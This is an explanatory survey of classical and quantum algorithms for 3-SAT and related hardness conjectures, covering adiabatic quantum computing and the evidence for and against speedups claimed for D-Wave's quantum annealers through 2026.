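For large enough n, ordinary computers now have a faster proved method for 3-SAT than any quantum algorithm in the table. Its exponent of n/√log n eventually falls below the n/2 of Grover's search and the 0.21n of the amplified walk. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, conclude that quantum backtracking no longer offers an asymptotic advantage on 3-SAT. It still gives a quadratic speedup over the classical backtracking it starts from, but that is no longer the best classical method. A quantum computer could also run the new algorithms, but no quantum algorithm is known to be faster.

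A quantum version of either algorithm could restore the quantum lead, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The standard quantum tools don't fit these algorithms well. Amplitude amplification helps when a few of many attempts succeed, whereas the new algorithms compute an exact sum of a huge number of terms, all of which matter. Quantum computers gain very little on black-box sums. To decide whether N hidden bits contain an odd number of 1s, a quantum computer needs N/2 queries, half as many as an ordinary one. An algorithm that reads the formula might avoid this limit. Even a full quadratic speedup would only halve the exponent, which is still far from polynomial time.

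Because the new algorithms count solutions, they can also help ordinary computers simulate quantum ones. A program can compute an amplitude from the solution counts of a few formulas, but these formulas need more variables as the circuit gets more gates. Meichanetzidis and colleagues calculate that the method beats direct simulation of n qubits only when the circuit has far fewer than n√log n gates. Shor's algorithm uses about n² log n gates, so the quantum advantage in factoring is unaffected.

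The new running time also grows faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP and NP versus BQP remain open. The improvement does not carry over to every NP-complete problem, either. Fortnow's examples are Subset Sum, for which the best classical algorithms still take about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities and still takes about 2ⁿ. Both problems can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the speedup is lost. Quantum algorithms therefore remain faster for some NP-complete problems. For example, Ambainis and others found a quantum algorithm for the travelling salesman problem that takes about 1.728ⁿ steps.

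*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) gives a more general result. If a machine that can guess perfectly solves a problem in t steps, an ordinary machine can solve it in 2 to the power O(t log log t/√log t) steps. This applies to every problem in NP, but t is the time needed to write down and check the guess, which is often much larger than the n in the running times of the best known algorithms.

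### How far to trust hardness conjectures

Two more conjectures had been refuted earlier in October. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network takes about n³. Many theorists believed that neither exponent could be lowered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, present algorithms that take n¹·⁹⁹⁹² and n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵ steps, based on a discovery by Claude. For a million numbers, the first saves about 1% of the steps, but its overheads would more than cancel the gain. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding conjecture for sums of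 k numbers whenever k is odd.

The main evidence for these conjectures had been decades of failed attempts to refute them, and it was weaker than it looked. Claude's algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, so its main ingredient had been available for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar modifications without success. Theorists had also proved that 3SUM needs about n² steps if an algorithm may only test the signs of weighted sums of three inputs. That theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which uses other operations. Grover's limit also applies only to a restricted kind of algorithm, and the case against a fast quantum algorithm for 3-SAT likewise rests largely on failed attempts to find one.

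That is a reason for less confidence, but perhaps not much less. The refuted conjectures were about exact exponents, and they failed by small margins. The exponent for 3SUM fell from 2 to 1.9992, and the one for 3-SAT fell from δn to roughly n/√log n. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need an exponent that grows only like log n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, has not been refuted. It rules out algorithms whose exponent is n raised to any fixed power below 1, such as n⁰·⁹⁹. The paper shows that many results derived from ETH still hold under this hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. For instance, ETH implied that 3-SAT on formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines needs an exponent of about √n, and the older hypothesis still rules out n⁰·⁴⁹.

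The refutations did show that all 3-SAT formulas share some algebraic structure that an algorithm can use, which gives some hope for a fast quantum algorithm. But the known ways of using that structure have limits. Dias and Lima proved that one form of OpenAI's method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c, on most sufficiently dense random formulas. The limit doesn't cover OpenAI's other methods, but none of them comes close to polynomial time either.

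Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, had drafted a post two years earlier on why he believed in ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths. He now says he was right about one conjecture out of four, since AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which he also believed, and refuted the other three. In the draft, he noted that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. He found this a more persuasive reason to believe P ≠ NP than the long record of failed attempts to find such an algorithm, and he could cite nothing comparable for the three conjectures. His argument isn't a proof, but it has held up better than those conjectures, and it applies equally to quantum algorithms.

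AI systems have not settled P versus NP, and Fortnow doubts that he will live to see a proof "by man or machine". He thinks the recent proof of the algebraic analogue does not bring one much closer, because algebraic circuits may be far weaker than ordinary computation. For example, a randomised program can quickly tell whether such a circuit always computes zero, while the matching question about logical formulas is NP-complete. His forecast deserves some caution, since he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

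The systems' failure to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT is slight evidence that none exists. All three October refutations were algorithms, so if a reasonably short, fast algorithm for 3-SAT existed, these systems might have found it by now. Their failure to prove P ≠ NP is much less informative, because they might be unable to find a proof even if the statement is true.

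## How adiabatic quantum computing works and where it slows down

The quantum algorithms described so far are sequences of gates. Adiabatic quantum computing instead changes a physical system slowly and reads the answer from its final state. Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed it in 2000 to tackle NP-hard optimisation problems directly, but *Different Adiabatic Quantum Optimization Algorithms for the NP-Complete Exact Cover and 3SAT* (Choi, 2010) traces the same idea, under the name quantum annealing, to 1988.

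### Turning clauses into energies

The method gives every assignment an energy. Farhi, Goldstone and colleagues (2001), in *A Quantum Adiabatic Evolution Algorithm Applied to Random Instances*, set this energy equal to the number of clauses the assignment breaks. In the seven-clause formula, 101 has energy 0 and the other seven assignments have energy 1. An engineer can build qubits with these energies without knowing the solution, because each clause adds a penalty for one combination of three qubit values. The solution is the system's **ground state**, its state of lowest energy. Cooling alone may not bring the system to that state, for the same reason that soap films often miss the shortest network.

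Some hardware allows only energies that depend on single qubits or pairs of qubits, which physicists call the Ising form. Exact Cover, another NP-complete problem, fits this form well. In the version that Farhi and colleagues used, each clause requires exactly one of three bits to be 1. For bits a, b and c, the penalty (a + b + c − 1)² is 0 when the clause holds, 1 when none or two of the bits are 1, and 4 when all three are. Since a² = a for a bit, it multiplies out to

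1 − a − b − c + 2ab + 2ac + 2bc

which has no term involving all three bits. The qubits therefore behave like small magnets, each with its own preferred direction and each pushing against some of the others.

The computer starts with a different system, in which a sideways magnetic field acts on every qubit. Its ground state is easy to prepare, because it is the equal superposition of all assignments. Over a time T, the computer turns this field down and the clause energies up. If H stands for the rule that sets the energies, called the Hamiltonian, then a fraction s of the way along it is

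H(s) = (1 − s)H_start + sH_problem

Under the adiabatic theorem, a system that begins in its ground state stays close to it if the system is changed slowly enough. The speed limit depends on the spectral gap, the energy difference between the ground state and the next state up. When the gap is small, even a slow change can push the system into the higher state. At constant speed, the running time grows roughly as 1/g², where g is the smallest gap along the way. A gap that shrinks as 1/n³ gives about n⁶ steps, which is polynomial, while a gap of 2⁻ⁿᐟ² gives about 2ⁿ, which is exponential.

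### The gap in the search problem

For most formulas nobody can calculate the gap, but for black-box search it has an exact formula. The seven-clause formula is an example of such a search, since its energies only distinguish the solution from everything else. Roland and Cerf (2001), in *Quantum Search by Local Adiabatic Evolution*, used a starting system that gives energy 0 to the equal superposition and energy 1 to every state at right angles to it. With N assignments, the gap is then

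g(s) = √(1 − 4(1 − 1/N)s(1 − s))

In an adiabatic search over N assignments, the gap between the two lowest energy levels is smallest halfway through, where it equals 1/√N. A search run at constant speed therefore takes time of order N, which is no better than checking the assignments one by one.

The gap is that small only near the middle of the path. With a million assignments, it is below 0.002 for about 0.17% of the path. Roland and Cerf made the speed at each moment proportional to the square of the gap, so the computer slows down near the middle and moves quickly elsewhere. This reduces the running time to order √N.

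| Assignments (N) | Gap a third of the way | Gap halfway | Time at constant speed | Time at adjusted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 8 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 0.33 | 0.001 | 1 million | 1,570 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.33 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The times are in arbitrary units, which depend on how much error the user accepts. Roland and Cerf also proved that no other schedule does better than order √N here, which matches the limit on black-box search. Their adjustment works because the gap follows the same known curve wherever the solution is. With an ordinary 3-SAT formula, the user doesn't know in advance where the gap will be small or how small it will be.

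### The evidence from 20 bits

A formula's clauses might keep the gap much larger than in black-box search, and in 2001 Farhi and colleagues reported encouraging signs of this. They simulated the method on random Exact Cover problems with 10 to 20 bits and exactly one solution, which they expected to be the hardest kind. For each size, they took 75 problems and found the median running time needed for a one in eight chance of success. A quadratic curve fitted these medians. They then ran 100 new problems of each size for the time the curve predicted, and even the worst success rates hardly fell as the problems grew.

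If that trend had continued, quantum computers would have solved typical hard cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. But Farhi and colleagues pointed out that a method must work on every input to solve an NP-complete problem, and that they had already found a structured family of inputs on which their success rates dropped sharply. They had also tested only tiny problems. The largest they could simulate in a few months of computing used 20 qubits, which meant tracking about two million numbers, whereas an ordinary computer could try all 2²⁰ assignments in virtually no time. GSAT, a standard classical search program, also slowed down only gradually over this range. Aaronson later remarked that the evidence would have been much more convincing if classical algorithms had taken exponential time on the same problems.

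### A deep hole that the computer misses

Van Dam, Mosca and Vazirani replied the same year in *How Powerful is Adiabatic Quantum Computation?* They first showed that the black-box limit doesn't rule out a fast adiabatic method for 3-SAT. The computer uses the formula only through the number of clauses that each assignment breaks, but those numbers give far more information than a plain "true" or "false". Knowing them for every assignment with at most three 1s is enough to calculate them for all the others. With 100 variables, that takes 166,751 queries instead of 2¹⁰⁰, so a bound on queries can't show that the method is slow.

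A direct analysis of the gap shows that the method fails in the following case. Take n bits, and let the energy of each string be the number of 1s in it, except that the string of all 1s has the minimum energy, −1. Everywhere else, the energy slopes down towards the string of all 0s. Until near the end of the run, the ground state follows this slope, and its amplitude on the all-1s string is at most 1/√2ⁿ, so that string's low energy barely affects it. The ground state then has to switch from the all-0s string to the all-1s string. During the switch, the gap is at most of order n/√2ⁿ, so the running time is at least of order 2ⁿ/n². If we know that the energy depends only on the number of 1s, an ordinary computer can find the minimum in n + 1 checks.

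Van Dam and Vazirani extended the argument to a family of 3-SAT formulas. Other early failures depended on unhelpful choices in setting up the algorithm. *Exponential complexity of an adiabatic algorithm for an NP-complete problem* proves a formula for the gap in 3-SAT, but its starting system, like Roland and Cerf's, treats all assignments alike and so ignores which of them differ by a single bit. Farhi, Goldstone and colleagues (2009) called that choice "perverse and avoidable" in *Quantum Adiabatic Algorithms, Small Gaps, and Different Paths*.

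### Two distant solutions and one extra clause

Another challenge may be more serious, because it might affect typical formulas. Suppose a formula has two solutions, A and B, that differ in many variables. While some of the sideways field remains, their energies differ slightly, because the field mixes each solution with its neighbours, and A's neighbours have different energies from B's. Suppose B has the lower energy. Now add a clause that A satisfies and B breaks. A is the ground state at the very end, but B still is a little earlier. A computer that has followed the ground state will therefore be at B and must change many variables at once to reach A.

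It can do this only by **tunnelling**, in which a quantum system passes through an energy barrier instead of climbing over it. The strength of the tunnelling sets the gap at the switch, and that strength falls exponentially with the number of variables that have to change.

Altshuler, Krovi and Roland (2009), in *Anderson localization casts clouds over adiabatic quantum optimization*, argued that such switches are almost unavoidable in large random Exact Cover problems. They compared the computer to an electron trapped in one region of a very disordered material, an effect known as Anderson localisation. They estimated that the energy difference between two solutions grows as √N for N bits. The switch can therefore come later in larger problems, when less of the field is left to drive the tunnelling. By their estimate, the smallest gap shrinks faster than exponentially. In one random 200-bit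 problem, they found a switch between assignments that differed in 60 bits.

Simulations of larger problems supported the pessimistic conclusion, though not necessarily this explanation. *First order phase transition in the Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm* (2009) reports abrupt changes in the ground state once Exact Cover problems with a single solution have more than about 100 bits. At 128 bits, slightly more than half of the 50 problems had such a change. A fit to problems with at most 20 bits could not have revealed this. Hen and Young (2011), in *Exponential Complexity of the Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm for certain Satisfiability Problems*, found that problems that were harder for the adiabatic method were also harder for WalkSAT, a classical program that repairs broken clauses much as Schöning's walk does.

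An exponentially small gap is a more serious problem than it once seemed, because the 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT also work for this version of Exact Cover. With such a gap, an adiabatic quantum computer would be slower than an ordinary computer running those algorithms, though only on extremely large instances.

### Why the failure isn't proved

Knysh and Smelyanskiy (2010), in *On the relevance of avoided crossings away from quantum critical point*, identified a problem with the localisation argument. Random Exact Cover problems have exponentially many solutions, roughly e to the power 0.021N just before the last clause rules them all out. That is about 65 solutions at 200 bits but over a billion at 1,000. The computer follows the solution with the lowest energy, and when there are so many solutions, the next-lowest is usually close to it in energy. The relevant energy difference then shouldn't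 keep growing as √N. Altshuler and colleagues had simulated up to 200 bits, where this effect is barely visible. Knysh and Smelyanskiy went up to 1,000 and saw the growth level off, although they couldn't exclude a very slow increase. They disputed only this mechanism and drew no conclusion about the method's speed.

Choi objected that a problem can have many energy functions. In Exact Cover, for instance, one can add an extra penalty whenever two bits in the same clause are both 1. No solution has two such bits, so the solutions stay the same, but the other energies change and the localisation argument no longer applies as it stands. Farhi and colleagues showed in 2009 that changing the starting system can also help. They built 3-SAT formulas to contain the two-solution trap, then varied the starting fields at random. With substantial probability, the new path avoided the trap. They didn't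 know whether this would work for random formulas, which may have exponentially many assignments that break only a few clauses.

Dickson and Amin, who worked at D-Wave, a company that builds annealing machines, went further in *Does Adiabatic Quantum Optimization Fail for NP-complete Problems?* (2010). For an NP-hard problem about networks, they showed that a path without these switches always exists, at least in an approximate calculation. But one of their ways to construct such a path requires knowing the solution, and another, which uses information from failed runs, doesn't cover every case. They acknowledged that the gap could still be tiny for other reasons. Their argument makes it harder to prove that the adiabatic method fails, but gives little reason to expect it to succeed.

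Ars Technica overstated the work of Altshuler and colleagues in 2010, reporting that it had all but ruled out a quantum speedup for NP-complete problems. Aaronson, in *Fighting Hype with Hype*, agreed that quantum computers probably can't solve those problems in polynomial time but objected that the paper did not come close to proving it. Altshuler's paper covers one algorithm with one kind of path, and it considers only random Exact Cover problems drawn in one particular way. The method might do well on others. The paper also relies on approximations that physicists find plausible but nobody has proved.

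### Two meanings of "adiabatic"

The Ars Technica report also relied on a theorem from *Adiabatic Quantum Computation is Equivalent to Standard Quantum Computation*, which shows that adiabatic computers are as powerful as any quantum computer. The theorem applies to a much more general machine than the one Altshuler and colleagues studied, so the failure of their machine would not imply that all quantum computers fail. The general machine's final ground state records an entire quantum computation rather than the solution to an optimisation problem, so it could run Shor's algorithm, for example. The machine that Altshuler and colleagues studied must end with a plain list of energies, one per assignment, and Choi notes that this restricted version is no longer equivalent to the circuit model.

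The theorem doesn't make annealing machines such as D-Wave's equivalent to a general quantum computer. It assumes an ideal, isolated system that stays in its ground state. A real annealer typically offers only Ising energies and a sideways field, and its surroundings are never perfectly cold. Farhi and colleagues suggested in 2001 that a cold device might resist errors better than a computer made of gates. But where the gap is much smaller than the typical energy of the surrounding heat, the heat can knock the system out of its ground state, and running more slowly gives it more time to do so.

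### When tunnelling helps

The usual classical comparison is **simulated annealing**, a program that changes one bit at a time. It always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts a worse assignment, but does so less often as it runs. It has to climb over barriers, so tall ones stop it even when they are thin. Tunnelling depends strongly on a barrier's width, so it helps most when the barrier is tall and thin.

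Suppose the energy of a 100-bit string is the number of 1s, plus a large penalty if there are exactly 25. Simulated annealing starts with about 50 ones, goes down to 26 and gets stuck, because every route to the all-0s string passes through 25. The barrier is only one bit thick, so a quantum state can tunnel through it. Ben Reichardt, building on work by Farhi and colleagues, constructed 3-SAT formulas of this general kind, on which the adiabatic method takes polynomial time and simulated annealing takes exponential time. The adiabatic method therefore has an advantage over simulated annealing, but not over every classical program. In the 100-bit example, a program that tries one string for each possible number of 1s finishes in 101 checks.

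Wide barriers can make the adiabatic method slower than trying every assignment. *The Short Path Algorithm Applied to a Toy Model* (2019) examines a system where this happens from only about 10 bits onwards. In a version where the best solution sits in a narrower valley, the adiabatic time for N bits grows as about 2^(1.5N), while the time for a simple greedy search with amplitude amplification grows as about 2^(0.22N).

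### Proved speedups with an oracle

Adiabatic computers can beat every classical algorithm if the problem is a black box. András Gilyén, Matthew Hastings and Umesh Vazirani proved this for a maze similar to the one made of two joined trees. The computer starts at the entrance and queries an oracle to find out which points are connected. The gap never falls below one over a polynomial, so the computer reaches the exit in polynomial time. The number of queries any classical algorithm needs grows faster than every polynomial.

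The maze is not an optimisation problem, and its adiabatic path isn't the simple one described above. Leng, Wu and colleagues removed both limitations in *(Sub)Exponential Quantum Speedup for Optimization* (2025). They turned the maze into an energy function on n-bit strings through a series of translations that preserve the gap. Following the straight path from start to finish at constant speed finds the function's minimum in polynomial time. A classical algorithm needs at least e to the power nᶜ queries, for some constant c > 0, even to get close to the minimum value.

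Neither the quantum computer's speed nor the classical computer's slowness in this result carries over to NP-complete problems. The quantum computer is fast because the function contains a disguised maze designed to keep the gap large, and nobody has shown that the energies of an arbitrary formula have a similar structure. The classical computer is slow because it can learn about the function only by evaluating it on one string at a time, whereas with 3-SAT it can read the clauses.

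## What quantum annealing machines have been shown to do

On 13 February 2007, the Canadian company D-Wave demonstrated a 16-qubit annealing chip called Orion at the Computer History Museum in California. D-Wave used it to find a molecule similar to a known drug, draw up a seating plan and solve a Sudoku puzzle. None of this showed a quantum advantage, because an ordinary computer can try all 65,536 possible settings of 16 bits in a fraction of a second.

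Aaronson and Umesh Vazirani both wrote letters to correct the *Economist* article mentioned earlier, which said quantum computers could solve NP-complete problems in "one shot". D-Wave itself claimed less. Geordie Rose, one of its founders, said that no computer was ever likely to solve NP-complete problems exactly, and that the company had designed Orion to find approximate solutions quickly. Aaronson still objected that lay readers could check the company's simplifications only against its own publicity. D-Wave has since built machines with thousands of qubits, and outside researchers have tested them, so readers no longer have to rely on the company's publicity.

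### How to measure a speedup

An annealer often misses the lowest-energy state, so the length of a single run doesn't show how long it takes to find that state. *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014) used the **time to solution**, which is the length of one run multiplied by the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of finding the state at least once. If a run takes 20 microseconds and succeeds 10% of the time, the user needs 44 runs, and the time to solution is 0.88 milliseconds.

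The speedup is the classical time to solution divided by the quantum one. The most important question is whether this ratio keeps growing as the problems get larger. A large but constant ratio may only mean that the quantum chip is fast, and adding processors to the classical computer can reduce it.

The ratio can also grow for reasons other than a quantum speedup. Suppose an annealer can't run for less than 20 microseconds, but small problems need only one. Its times on small problems are then longer than necessary and hardly rise at first as the problems grow, so it seems to gain on a well-tuned classical program. A larger problem also uses more of the annealer's qubits, which all work at once, while a single processor core changes one bit after another. Rønnow and colleagues corrected for this parallelism by dividing the ratio by the number of qubits.

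Finally, the ratio depends on which classical method the quantum machine is compared with. Rønnow and colleagues reserved the term "quantum speedup" for an advantage over the best classical method available. They called an advantage over a classical program that takes the same approach, such as simulated annealing, a "limited" quantum speedup. Rønnow and colleagues attributed the more favorable results for D-Wave in some earlier tests to comparison with general-purpose software running on one processor core.

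Researchers tested a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits on random **spin glasses**. Each connection between two qubits is randomly set to lower the energy either when they match or when they differ, and usually no setting of the qubits satisfies every connection. Finding the lowest energy of a spin glass is NP-hard in general. However, each qubit on this chip connected to at most six others, nearly all of them close by. An exact program can exploit this, as it can in a 3-SAT formula whose clauses involve only neighbouring variables. For the full 512-qubit layout, it considers roughly 2³³ combinations at a time, or about 9 billion, instead of 2⁵¹².

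Rønnow and colleagues found that D-Wave's machine showed no overall speedup over simulated annealing. Its performance relative to simulated annealing mostly improved with problem size at first, then worsened on larger problems. On individual 503-qubit problems, D-Wave was sometimes ten times faster, but often at least a hundred times slower. Results for one type of spin glass hinted at a limited speedup on some problems, but this could have been an artefact, since the machine's shortest possible run was longer than ideal at every size tested. The researchers left open whether the machine would do better on other kinds of problem.

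### Google's hundred-million-fold speedup

Denchev, Boixo and colleagues at Google (2015), in *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*, designed such a problem, whose instances have the tall, thin energy barriers that favour tunnelling. Each instance is built from pairs of eight-qubit clusters. In each pair, a strong field pulls one cluster down, and a field less than half as strong pulls the other up. Early in the run, each cluster follows its own field, but in the best solution both point down, because the connections between them outweigh the weaker field. Flipping the second cluster one qubit at a time raises the energy at first, because it breaks connections inside the cluster. A quantum system can tunnel through this barrier by flipping all eight qubits together.

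The researchers linked many of these pairs at random into networks of up to 945 qubits. On the largest, the D-Wave 2X reached the best solution about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing on a single core. Based on the published figures, the classical program would need about 109 days of computing, while the D-Wave 2X would need a twentieth of a second of annealing.

Denchev and colleagues said that they had designed the problem to make simulated annealing fail, and that the result was not a quantum speedup. They also ran quantum Monte Carlo, a classical program that imitates tunnelling. It was up to 100 million times slower than the D-Wave machine, but its running time grew with problem size at about the same rate.

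Other classical programs did far better. The Hamze–de Freitas–Selby algorithm treats four qubits as a single unit and changes large groups of these units together, so the barrier inside a cluster never forms. Denchev and colleagues acknowledged that programs like this could match or beat D-Wave's machine on most problems that fitted its wiring. In 2016 Salvatore Mandrà and colleagues tried a range of classical methods on Google's instances and found that the quantum advantage held only against what they called sequential methods, such as simulated annealing.

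*Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) similarly reports, with 95% confidence, that a D-Wave machine scaled better than simulated annealing on another family of specially built problems. But simulated quantum annealing, which runs on an ordinary computer, scaled best by a wide margin. These experiments are good evidence that tunnelling can help an annealer, but they give little reason to buy one for solving practical problems.

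### Good answers instead of the best one

The Google team expected short-range tunnelling to help most in finding a good solution quickly. Near the bottom of the energy range, the next better solution usually differs in a large share of the bits, too many for the machine to flip at once. So an annealer might do better if it only had to come close to the best solution, as D-Wave originally intended.

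Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024), in *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing* (published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2025), tested approximate optimization on a D-Wave Advantage. The problems were random spin glasses on a nearly flat network, with connection strengths that the hardware had to set precisely. To suppress errors, they used three physical qubits for each bit of the problem, plus a fourth that penalised disagreement among the three, and took a majority vote at the end. This left 142 to 1,322 usable bits. They compared the machine with PT-ICM, a classical algorithm that runs many copies of a problem at different temperatures, swaps them and flips whole clusters of bits. PT-ICM had the best known scaling on most earlier D-Wave benchmarks.

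The time to get within a chosen percentage of the lowest energy grew roughly as a fixed power of the number of bits:

| Allowed distance from the best energy | Annealer's exponent | PT-ICM's exponent | Growth in time for ten times as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.69 | 1.93 | 49-fold against 85-fold |
| 1.25% | 1.15 | 1.87 | 14-fold against 74-fold |
| 1.5%, without error suppression | 1.60 | 1.86 | 40-fold against 72-fold |

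This claim was stronger than Google's, because the problems were random and the competing algorithm was a serious one. It was also narrow, since PT-ICM scaled better when the answer had to be closer than 1% to the optimum, and the most striking exponent, 1.15, rests on only the three largest problem sizes. The times also exclude programming the chip and reading its qubits. Reading out one sample could take 200 microseconds, while a run could be as short as half a microsecond.

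The task is also not NP-hard, at least in this form. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but on a flat network an ordinary computer can get within any fixed percentage of it in time proportional to the number of bits. For example, it can cut the network into blocks of a fixed size, solve each block exactly and ignore the connections between blocks. If the blocks are large enough, those connections make up only a tiny share of the total energy. Munoz Bauza and Lidar pointed out that a linear-time method exists, although it is far too slow to use. They expected no more than a polynomial speedup from the annealer.

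A better classical method appeared within months. Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, ran a **simulated bifurcation machine** on exactly the same problems. Despite its name, this is a program for ordinary graphics processors. It simulates coupled oscillators, one per bit, and slowly changes a setting until each settles on the positive or negative side, which gives the bit's value. With one graphics processor and all overheads included, it matched or beat the annealer's scaling for targets up to about 1%. When Pawłowski and colleagues counted only computing time, as Munoz Bauza and Lidar had done for the annealer, it did so for every target.

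Pawłowski and colleagues then tested problems of up to 38,320 bits, which would require a D-Wave machine with at least 150,000 qubits. The exponents became much steadier at these sizes, and the researchers concluded that the original problems had been too small to show how either method scales.

D-Wave's annealer still scaled better than simulated bifurcation on one kind of problem, three-dimensional spin glasses, if only the annealing time was counted. The advantage disappeared when the time for programming and readout, which users also have to wait for, was included. Pawłowski and colleagues think a future machine with much lower overheads might show a real advantage, which seems a fair reading of the data.

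### Simulating magnets

D-Wave's most prominent claim concerns physics rather than optimisation. In *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), King, Nocera and colleagues used the qubits to model a magnetic material. They changed the sideways field and the couplings so quickly, often within 7 or 20 nanoseconds, that the system had no time to settle into its ground state. The task was to sample the state it ended up in, and in particular to find how strongly each pair of qubits was correlated.

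An ordinary computer can calculate these correlations for small systems, and the annealer's results closely matched those calculations. On the largest systems the team could check, a standard measure of magnetic order was typically within 1% of the correct value. For bigger systems, up to 567 qubits, the team showed that the results followed the scaling laws physicists expect. They estimated that matching this accuracy on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, would take millions of years per problem with the best classical method they had found. It would also require more memory than Frontier has and more electricity than the world uses in a year.

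The estimate applied to the matrix product state, a way of compressing the quantum state that arranges the qubits in a line. This method works badly for two- and three-dimensional materials, because neighbouring qubits can end up far apart in the line. King and colleagues had also tried methods that suit the material's shape better, but these became inaccurate at the slower 20-nanosecond setting.

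Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) made one of those better-suited methods work in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*. A **tensor network** stores the quantum state as a table of numbers for each qubit, with links between the tables that record how the qubits are entangled. King and colleagues had kept the tables small throughout. Tindall and colleagues updated much larger tables using belief propagation, an approximation that takes little compute, and used more careful calculations only for the final correlations.

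Their errors were lower than the annealer's on a cylinder and a diamond-like crystal, and about the same on a cubic lattice. For a fixed annealing time, the computing time grew only in proportion to the number of qubits. On a diamond lattice of 192 qubits, too large for the matrix product method, they computed all 18,336 pairs of correlations at two levels of detail, and the results differed by only about 2%. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) reports accuracy comparable to the annealer's using a different classical technique, with computing requirements that grew polynomially.

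D-Wave's researchers replied in *Comment on "Dynamics of disordered quantum systems"* (2025), praising the new simulations and granting that they had lower errors in some cases. But they argued that their own main claim still stood, because Tindall and colleagues had not attempted the most complex lattice, the largest three-dimensional systems or the longest annealing times. This argument is reasonable, but it defends a smaller claim. The estimate of millions of years assumed that nobody would find a better classical method, and researchers found one for some of the lattices almost at once. *Science* published the work of Tindall and colleagues in 2026. Hernández's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (2026) reported it in *Physics World* as a win for classical computing on some spin glasses.

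Even if the experiment had fully succeeded, it would not have shown that annealers can solve NP-hard problems, because its task was to simulate quantum systems. Physicists first proposed quantum computers for that task, and it is where they most expect a large advantage. King and colleagues did connect their experiment to optimisation, arguing that the same dynamics help annealers find low-energy states, so the difficulty of simulating them "opens the door to quantum advantage in optimization and AI". But a classical program can compete with an annealer without simulating it. It only has to find an equally good answer, and simulated bifurcation does that without tracking any quantum state.

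The experiment's link to AI is even weaker. One of the four lattices connects every qubit in one group to every qubit in another, a pattern also found in some generative AI models. But the couplings were random, and the team did not train or run an AI model on the machine.

### The commercial claims of 2026

D-Wave's current machine, the Advantage2, has more than 4,400 qubits, each connected to as many as 20 others. Most industrial problems are too big for the chip or don't fit its wiring, so customers often use **hybrid solvers**. *When Does Quantum Annealing Outperform Classical Methods?* (2026) describes how these divide a large problem into pieces that fit on the chip, then combine the results with a classical search method. A hybrid solver's speed is therefore weak evidence about the quantum chip, since most of that speed may come from the classical part. Replacing the chip with a classical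 program and seeing whether performance changes would test this.

Three announcements from the second half of 2026 show why this matters:

- In July the American telecoms company AT&T agreed to expand its use of D-Wave's technology, beginning with what Telecompaper's *AT&T deploys D-Wave's quantum annealing to accelerate agentic AI network operations* describes as a supplement to its AI agents for finding and managing network faults. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *D-Wave携手AT&T扩大量子网络应用* (2026), an early test cut one network task from about an hour to under 15 seconds.
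- In August Scott (2026), in *D-Wave Quantum (NASDAQ: QBTS) Powers NTT DOCOMO's Second Production Quantum App*, reported that the Japanese mobile operator had put a second D-Wave application into full production, with 65% fewer network signals.
- In November Scott (2026), in *D-Wave (NASDAQ: QBTS) Cuts Optimization Time By 8x With Upgraded Stride Solver*, reported an eightfold gain in speed for one of the company's hybrid solvers.

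The AT&T test showed a speedup of at least 240 times, but the report doesn't identify the software that took an hour. If it was an old or general-purpose program, a good classical solver might have matched the speedup. The 12 million hours of avoided service interruptions in the report's headline came from AT&T's AI tool in 2025, before its planned integration with D-Wave's machine, so they are not evidence for quantum computing. The DOCOMO figure suggests that better optimisation was worthwhile, but doesn't show whether it required a quantum computer. A hybrid solver could become eight times faster through improvements to its classical half alone. None of the three figures shows how solving time grows with the size of the problem, so by the 2014 standard they are not evidence of a quantum speedup.

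Researchers outside the company have reported mixed results. *Beyond Quantum Advantage* (2026) tested an Advantage2 on the paint shop problem, which is NP-hard. In this problem, a fixed line of cars contains two of each model, and the two must be painted different colours. Only two colours are used, and the aim is to switch between them as rarely as possible along the line. The annealer did best with 40 models, averaging 0.329 colour changes per model, slightly better than a simulated gate-based quantum method. It was competitive on small instances but had no lasting advantage, because its results got worse on larger ones, probably due to hardware limits.

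Hybrid solvers have a better record. *Benchmarking quantum-annealing-based approaches for factory layout planning* (2026) lists earlier studies in which these solvers beat the classical methods tested, including one on large, densely connected problems and another on scheduling jobs in a factory. In a broader comparison with leading commercial solvers, performance depended heavily on the structure of the problem and how the user formulated it. Classical heuristics also have this dependence, which makes it hard to generalise from a single favourable benchmark.

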